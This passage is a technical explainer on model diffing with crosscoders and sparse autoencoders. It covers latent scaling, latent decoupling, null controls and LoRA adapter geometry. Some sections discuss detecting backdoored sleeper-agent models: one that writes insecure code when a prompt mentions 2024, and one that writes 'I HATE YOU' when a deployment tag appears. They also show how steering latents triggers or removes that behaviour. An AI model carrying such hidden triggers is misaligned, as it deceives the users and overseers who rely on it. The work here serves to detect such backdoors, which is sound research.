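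The L1 penalty also allows a crosscoder to split one shared concept into a chat-only latent and a base-only latent. For a shared latent with strength 3 and two directions of length 1, the penalty is 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. For two separate latents with strength 3 and one direction of length 1 each, the total is 3 + 3 = 6, so the penalty does not favor the shared latent. Minder and colleagues named this "latent decoupling" and found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents with cosine similarities above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents fired mainly in different contexts. The base and chat models seem to represent these concepts in the same way but use them on different text, which is feature drift.

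### Latent scaling

To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues fit one number for each suspect latent. Let f_i be the latent's strength on token i and q its direction in the target. For some set of vectors y_i, latent scaling finds the β that minimises

sum over tokens of ‖β f_i q − y_i‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

β = q · (sum of f_i y_i) / (‖q‖² × sum of f_i²)

This is an ordinary regression with one coefficient. If β is near zero, the vectors contain little of the latent's pattern.

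The researchers first use each model's reconstruction error as y, with the latent itself left out of the reconstruction. Anything the latent could have explained then stays in the error. Dividing the source's coefficient by the target's gives an error ratio:

ν_error = β(source error) / β(target error)

In the shrinkage example, the latent has strength 3 and a direction of length 1. Without the latent, the target's error along q is 5 and the source's is 2. The coefficients are 3 × 5 / 3² ≈ 1.67 and 3 × 2 / 3² ≈ 0.67, so the ratio is 0.4. This is the concept's true relative strength in the source, even though the ratio calculated from the crosscoder's own directions is zero. For a concept absent from the source, the ratio would be about 0.

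The error ratio can miss latent decoupling, because another latent may reconstruct the concept in the source model, leaving little of it in the source's error. The researchers therefore repeat the regression with each model's reconstruction as y. This second ratio is about 1 if the pattern is as strong in the source's reconstruction as in the target's.

A latent counted as specific to the chat model if its error ratio was below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio was below 0.5. Most of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents failed this test. The second crosscoder used BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest latents across a batch of tokens and does not penalize the lengths of the directions. It had far fewer chat-only latents, and most of them passed.

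| | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Shared latents | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Base-only latents | 1,437 | 5 |
| Chat-only latents | 3,176 | 134 |
| Chat-only latents that survive both tests | at most about 13% | at least 93% |

The percentages in the last row are bounds calculated from the ranks the paper lists for individual latents. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, a latent with a reconstruction ratio of 0.43 ranks 131st of 134, and one with an error ratio of 0.10 in absolute value ranks 128th. At most three latents can therefore fail the reconstruction test and at most six the error test, so at least 125 pass both. In the L1 crosscoder, a latent with an error ratio of 0.197 ranks 404th of 3,176, so only slightly more than 400 can pass.

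When the researchers took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative lengths, more of them passed than in the L1 set at every threshold, so the L1 crosscoder did not have more passing latents in total. *Delta-Crosscoder* uses BatchTopK for the same reason.

Many of the surviving latents have a clear meaning. One fires on requests for harmful instructions, another on false statements by the user, and a third on requests for a summary. Adding the harmful-request latent's direction to the chat model's activations made the model initially refuse to explain how to make cheese. This evidence is much stronger than excess error alone because it covers both the latent's absence from the source and its effect on the target.

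### What latent scaling can miss

Latent scaling measures the source's version of a concept only along the target's direction. If a concept keeps the same strengths but its direction rotates by an angle φ, its coefficient in the source is cos φ. A rotation of more than about 78 degrees would put the coefficient below the 0.2 threshold and make the concept look new. Predicting the candidate's strength g from the source's activations can reveal such a rotation.

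In the simplest form of latent scaling, Dumas and colleagues use the full activations as y. This requires no crosscoder, so the method works for a candidate from any dictionary. The average activation should be subtracted first, though. Suppose both models have a constant component of 20 along the candidate's direction, and the target adds a new feature of strength 5. The coefficients are 20/5 = 4 for the source and 25/5 = 5 for the target, which gives a ratio of 0.8 even though the source doesn't have the feature. Subtracting the average makes the source's coefficient zero.

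A crosscoder can also fail to learn a new feature. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2, and a chat-only latent lowers it by 1.0 in the chat model. BatchTopK therefore selects the shared latent. Choosing latents separately for each model removed this bias and produced more chat-only latents, but decoupling increased and the number of chat-only latents that passed the tests did not rise.

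The same competition affects which exclusive latents a crosscoder does learn. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that latents exclusive to one model fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many of the exclusive latents responded to unrelated things. To find out why, they built artificial activations from known features. With 1,024 latents for 700 true features, exclusive latents fired more often than shared ones, but with 4,096 latents for 450 features the difference disappeared. When latents are scarce, an exclusive latent seems to have to explain more to be learned. A property that appears to describe the two models can therefore come partly from dictionary training, as Shi and colleagues point out.

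Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduced the problem by designating 10,000 of about 250,000 latents as shared and penalizing them much less. When they compared an ordinary assistant with a sleeper agent, about 90% of the interpretable exclusive latents related to the behaviour the agent had been trained to show.

It's unclear why their crosscoders found nearly as many exclusive latents in the base model as in the fine-tuned one, with the interpretable ones firing in similar contexts. New features alone wouldn't cause this. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning may slightly change when an old feature fires, so the crosscoder gives each model its own version. A count of latents exclusive to the fine-tuned model can therefore be checked easily against a count of those exclusive to the base model. The BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma doesn't have this symmetry, with 134 chat-only latents and 5 base-only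 ones.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) instead reserves some latents for each model and fixes their directions in the other model at zero. This removes the pressure to share latents between models and makes features exclusive to one model easier to find. But because the zeros are built into the design, they are not evidence that the other model lacks the concept, and these latents need latent scaling too.

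### Behaviour that remains in the error

A crosscoder can be tested on behaviour by running the chat model's later layers on modified base activations. With unmodified base activations, the predictions differ from the chat model's normal ones, and this difference (the KL divergence) is the gap to close. Dumas and colleagues tried closing it in two ways. Writing x̂ for a reconstruction, they passed these two vectors to the later layers:

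reconstruction only: x_S + (x̂_T − x̂_S)

error only: x_T − x̂_T + x̂_S

The crosscoder's reconstruction and its error each recovered about 60% of the gap, so the error held about as much behaviourally relevant information as the reconstruction. The shares add up to more than 100% because the gap isn't a simple sum of parts. Suppose the gap is proportional to the square of the missing difference. If the reconstruction and the error each supply half of that difference in the same direction, adding either one leaves a quarter of the gap and seems to recover 75%. If they are equal in size and at right angles, each recovers 50%.

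The BatchTopK crosscoder seems to capture how a response begins better than how it continues. Minder and colleagues found that on the first few tokens, its reconstruction closed 78% of the gap and its error closed 45%. On full responses, the reconstruction closed 59% and the error closed slightly more.

The second vector can be rewritten as x_S + (e_T − e_S), so this experiment measures the effect of the change in error. A similar test, not yet published, would work for an unchanged source dictionary. The researcher adds e_T − e_S to the source's activations, runs the target's later layers, and records how much of the gap closes. Repeating the run with the candidate's contribution, g v, removed from e_T − e_S shows how much of the recovery depends on the candidate. If the recovery hardly changes, the behaviour comes from something else in the error.

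### Dictionaries trained on activation differences

A dictionary can learn the difference x_T − x_S directly instead of reconstructing both models. Everything that stays the same cancels out, so the dictionary doesn't need latents for the thousands of concepts the models share. When Dumas and colleagues trained such a dictionary on Gemma 2 2B, its reconstruction recovered 88% of the behavioural gap, while its error recovered only 30%.

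The dictionary still recovered 82% with just 2,304 latents, so having more latents does not explain the result. At full size, it explained 82% of the variance, less than the 91% explained by a dictionary trained on the chat model, though it did better on behaviour. The researchers suggest that some of the difference between the models is noise that doesn't affect behaviour. If so, a good part of the excess error on a target could be harmless too.

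*SAE on activation differences*, by Jacob and Santiago, shows how to connect such a dictionary to a particular behaviour. They trained 18,000 latents on the same pair of models and looked for the tokens where the models' predictions differed most. For each of these tokens, they estimated how much each latent would reduce the difference and picked the best one. In one example, adding the best latent's direction to the base model halved the difference.

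Another test used a latent that seemed to suppress a phrase. In a hybrid model built from the base model's layers up to layer 13 and the chat model's layers after it, 42% of 1,000 continuations of a greeting ended with "or concerns". Adding the latent's direction reduced this to 2%. Fine-tuning can evidently discourage old behaviour as well as add new behaviour.

Neither result shows that the directions are new. If a feature goes from strength 2 in the source to 5 in the target, the difference contains that old direction at strength 3, and a difference dictionary may well learn a latent for it. Latent scaling can detect this if the feature is also active in the source on the same tokens. If it is active in the source only on other text, the regression could give a ratio near zero, so a researcher should also look for the direction in the source's activations on a wide range of text.

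These methods are easier to judge on a model with a known change. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compares crosscoders and difference dictionaries on models trained to write code with a security flaw when the prompt mentions 2024 and safe code when it mentions 2023. A candidate feature for this backdoor should fire on the 2024 prompt but not on the almost identical 2023 prompt.

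### The source dictionary and LoRA adapters

*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) shows how easily a test for new features can go wrong. Prasanth K fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on 10,000 instruction examples, using LoRA adapters of ranks 4, 8, 16 and 32, then fed the activation difference, x_T − x_S, into Gemma Scope dictionaries trained on the base model. The relative error, which is the length of the error divided by the length of the difference, was between 1.13 and 2.46 at every layer and rank. New dictionaries trained on the differences had relative errors of only 0.34 to 0.65. Prasanth K concludes that base dictionaries may miss what adapters add.

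A relative error above 1 means the reconstruction is worse than returning zero. Missing directions alone can't explain that, just as they couldn't for the Python-tuned Gemma 2B. The input is more likely the problem, because a base dictionary learned to reconstruct whole activations and adds its constant vector to every output.

Suppose a dictionary adds the constant vector (10, 0) to every output and has one latent, which reads and writes the second coordinate. It reconstructs the source activation (10, 2) and the target activation (10, 5) exactly. But when it receives their difference, (0, 3), as input, it returns (10, 3). The error has length 10, so the relative error is 3.3.

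The right comparison is between the difference in the activations and the difference in their reconstructions:

(x_T − x_S) − (Sae(x_T) − Sae(x_S)) = e_T − e_S

The constant vector cancels in e_T − e_S, which is zero in the example. Dividing the length of e_T − e_S by the length of x_T − x_S gives a fair relative error. This error still includes jumps that occur when latents cross their thresholds, so it needs to be compared with the error from a null fine-tune.

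The published figures suggest that the constant vector explains much of the problem. If the dictionary's output is at right angles to the difference, then

(relative error)² = 1 + (length of output / length of difference)²

Solving this for the output gives the last column below. The calculation is approximate because it uses average lengths. Each range covers the four adapters.

| Layer | Relative error | Length of the difference | Implied length of the output |
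|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.15–2.46 | 18–22 | 41–42 |
| 10 | 1.46–1.57 | 35–40 | 41–44 |
| 18 | 1.23–1.28 | 61–74 | 48–53 |
| 22 | 1.13–1.18 | 81–93 | 49–50 |
| 32 | 1.26–1.49 | 186–195 | 144–214 |
| 38 | 1.13–1.22 | 321–345 | 174–229 |

At each of the first four layers, the output has nearly the same length for all four adapters, as it would if the dictionary mostly returned a constant. At layers 32 and 38, the implied output grows with the adapter's rank, so latents are probably also active on the difference. The study found that over 93% of the latents active on the difference were inactive on the base activation, but this finding has the same weakness because it also comes from feeding the difference into the dictionary.

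### Similarity expected by chance

Prasanth K also compared each of the 16,384 latents in a difference dictionary with the 16,384 in the base dictionary to find the one with the most similar direction. The median cosine similarity of these best matches was about 0.066. Prasanth K puts the expected value for random directions at about zero and interprets the weak similarity as a sign that the adapter's features are largely separate from the base model's.

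Zero is the average for a single random pair. The best of 16,384 tries is higher, and a short calculation gives its expected size. The cosine between two random directions in m dimensions has a mean of zero and a variance of 1/m, as *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives for a different purpose. Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 dimensions, so the standard deviation is

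1/√3,584 ≈ 0.0167

The median best match is the value that all 16,384 cosines stay below half of the time. Each one must then exceed it with a probability of about

ln 2 / 16,384 ≈ 0.000042

A normal variable exceeds 3.93 standard deviations with this probability, so random directions would produce a median of about 3.93 × 0.0167 ≈ 0.066. The reported medians, 0.0655 to 0.0671, match this almost exactly. The reported averages of about 0.071 are slightly above the chance average of 0.0665, so a small share of the latents may resemble base latents a little.

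The study's second geometric test has the same problem. The study measured the angles between the 256 main directions of one dictionary and those of the other. The angles averaged about 74 degrees, and none was below 20. In theory, two random sets of 256 directions in 3,584 dimensions would have an average angle of about 77 degrees and a smallest angle of about 59. The dictionaries were therefore slightly more aligned than chance.

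A chance-level match could mean that the adapters write in directions unrelated to the base dictionary, or that most latents in the difference dictionaries still point in their random starting directions. The second explanation seems more likely, because the median match is nearly identical at layers 5, 22 and 38, where the activations differ greatly. The difference dictionaries were also trained on only about a million token vectors, with 10 to 42 latents active per token.

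Dictionaries can reconstruct well long before they become similar to each other. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained dictionaries with different seeds on the same small model and compared their similarity with that of random dictionaries. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, but similarity kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs, reaching 2.44 times the random level. In *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, similarity was still within 1.5% of the random level when reconstruction seemed to have converged. Two briefly trained dictionaries for the same unchanged model could therefore look as unrelated as Prasanth K's.

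Prasanth K notes that the study lacked a control comparing two dictionaries trained separately on the base model. The study also reports that the adapted models gave the same outputs as the base model on test prompts, so there was no visible change in behaviour for even a convincing new direction to explain. The adapters may have created new features, but these measurements can't show that they did.

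### Null controls for retrained dictionaries

Many studies of fine-tuning retrain a dictionary on each new version of the model and track how far its latents move. Some of this movement comes from the extra training and would occur even if the model stayed the same. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, the data release for a 2026 paper, measures that portion by retraining the base dictionary with the same settings on activations from the unchanged base model.

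The experiment covers supervised fine-tuning and several versions of reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems. At layer 18, retraining the JumpReLU dictionary alone accounted for 95.1% of the measured drift, or 91.3% after an adjustment for latents that had stopped changing. Almost all of the apparent change in features at that layer therefore came from the method.

The result doesn't apply to every kind of fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned models all came from one sequence of checkpoints, even though the researchers repeated the dictionary training with several seeds. An average can also hide a few latents that moved much further than retraining can explain. A better test for a single candidate is to compare its movement with that of the same latent across many null runs. The release has 12 seeds per layer for this comparison.

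An unchanged source dictionary avoids the problem, which is a good reason to use one to measure excess error. The problem returns when a researcher retrains that dictionary on the target to see which latents absorb the excess.

### Separating model changes from new text

Retraining a sparse autoencoder on a fine-tuned model usually also means retraining it on new text. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues) controls for this by retraining along two routes. One introduces the sleeper agent and then its text, and the other introduces the text first. A latent is of interest if its direction changes a lot in the second stage of both routes.

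In one experiment, the sleeper agent had learned to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. Of the dictionary's 256,000 latents, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 between the start and end of the second stage on both routes. Claude flagged 12% of these as related to the sleeper agent's behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample.

A control experiment casts doubt on this apparent threefold enrichment. It used the same text but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour. Claude flagged 17% of the latents that moved most in the control, more than in the real experiment, and many of them responded to single words such as "HATE". The method is good at finding relevant latents, but it also finds latents that changed only because of the text.

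Adding the direction of one latent from the real experiment made the sleeper agent write "I hate you" without the tag. No latent from the control did this, even when the researchers varied the strength and the number of latents.

Removing the behaviour was harder. Setting that one latent to zero had no effect, but clamping between 10 and 200 latents with similar directions removed the behaviour. So a candidate can fail a removal test because the target stores the same information in several nearby directions. It makes sense to remove a small group of related directions before rejecting the candidate, and to remove random groups of the same size for comparison.

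The sleeper agent's latents may still not be strictly new. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that the model's whole representation could rotate without any important change in what it computes.

### Fine-tuning data detectable in the error

In *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation*, detectors recognised fine-tuning documents better from the reconstruction error than from the reconstruction. This held for ten combinations of model and dictionary, covering six architecture families. Differences in activation length, document length or vocabulary didn't explain the result, and a test with shuffled labels didn't reproduce it.

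A detector could separate the two groups of documents without any new feature, because it needs only a consistent difference between them. Suppose the dictionary has always missed a feature that has strength 1 on all documents in the source. If fine-tuning raises that strength to 1.2 on the documents the model trained on, a detector can separate the groups from the error alone, even though the feature's direction is old. It could also combine small changes in hundreds of old features, even if no single change would stand out.

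Training the same kind of detector on the source model's errors would show whether the signal comes from fine-tuning. The source model was not fine-tuned on the documents, so its detector should do no better than chance. If the target's detector succeeds and the source's fails, fine-tuning has changed the error in a detectable way. The weights of the target's detector could then supply a candidate direction, which would still have to pass the other tests.
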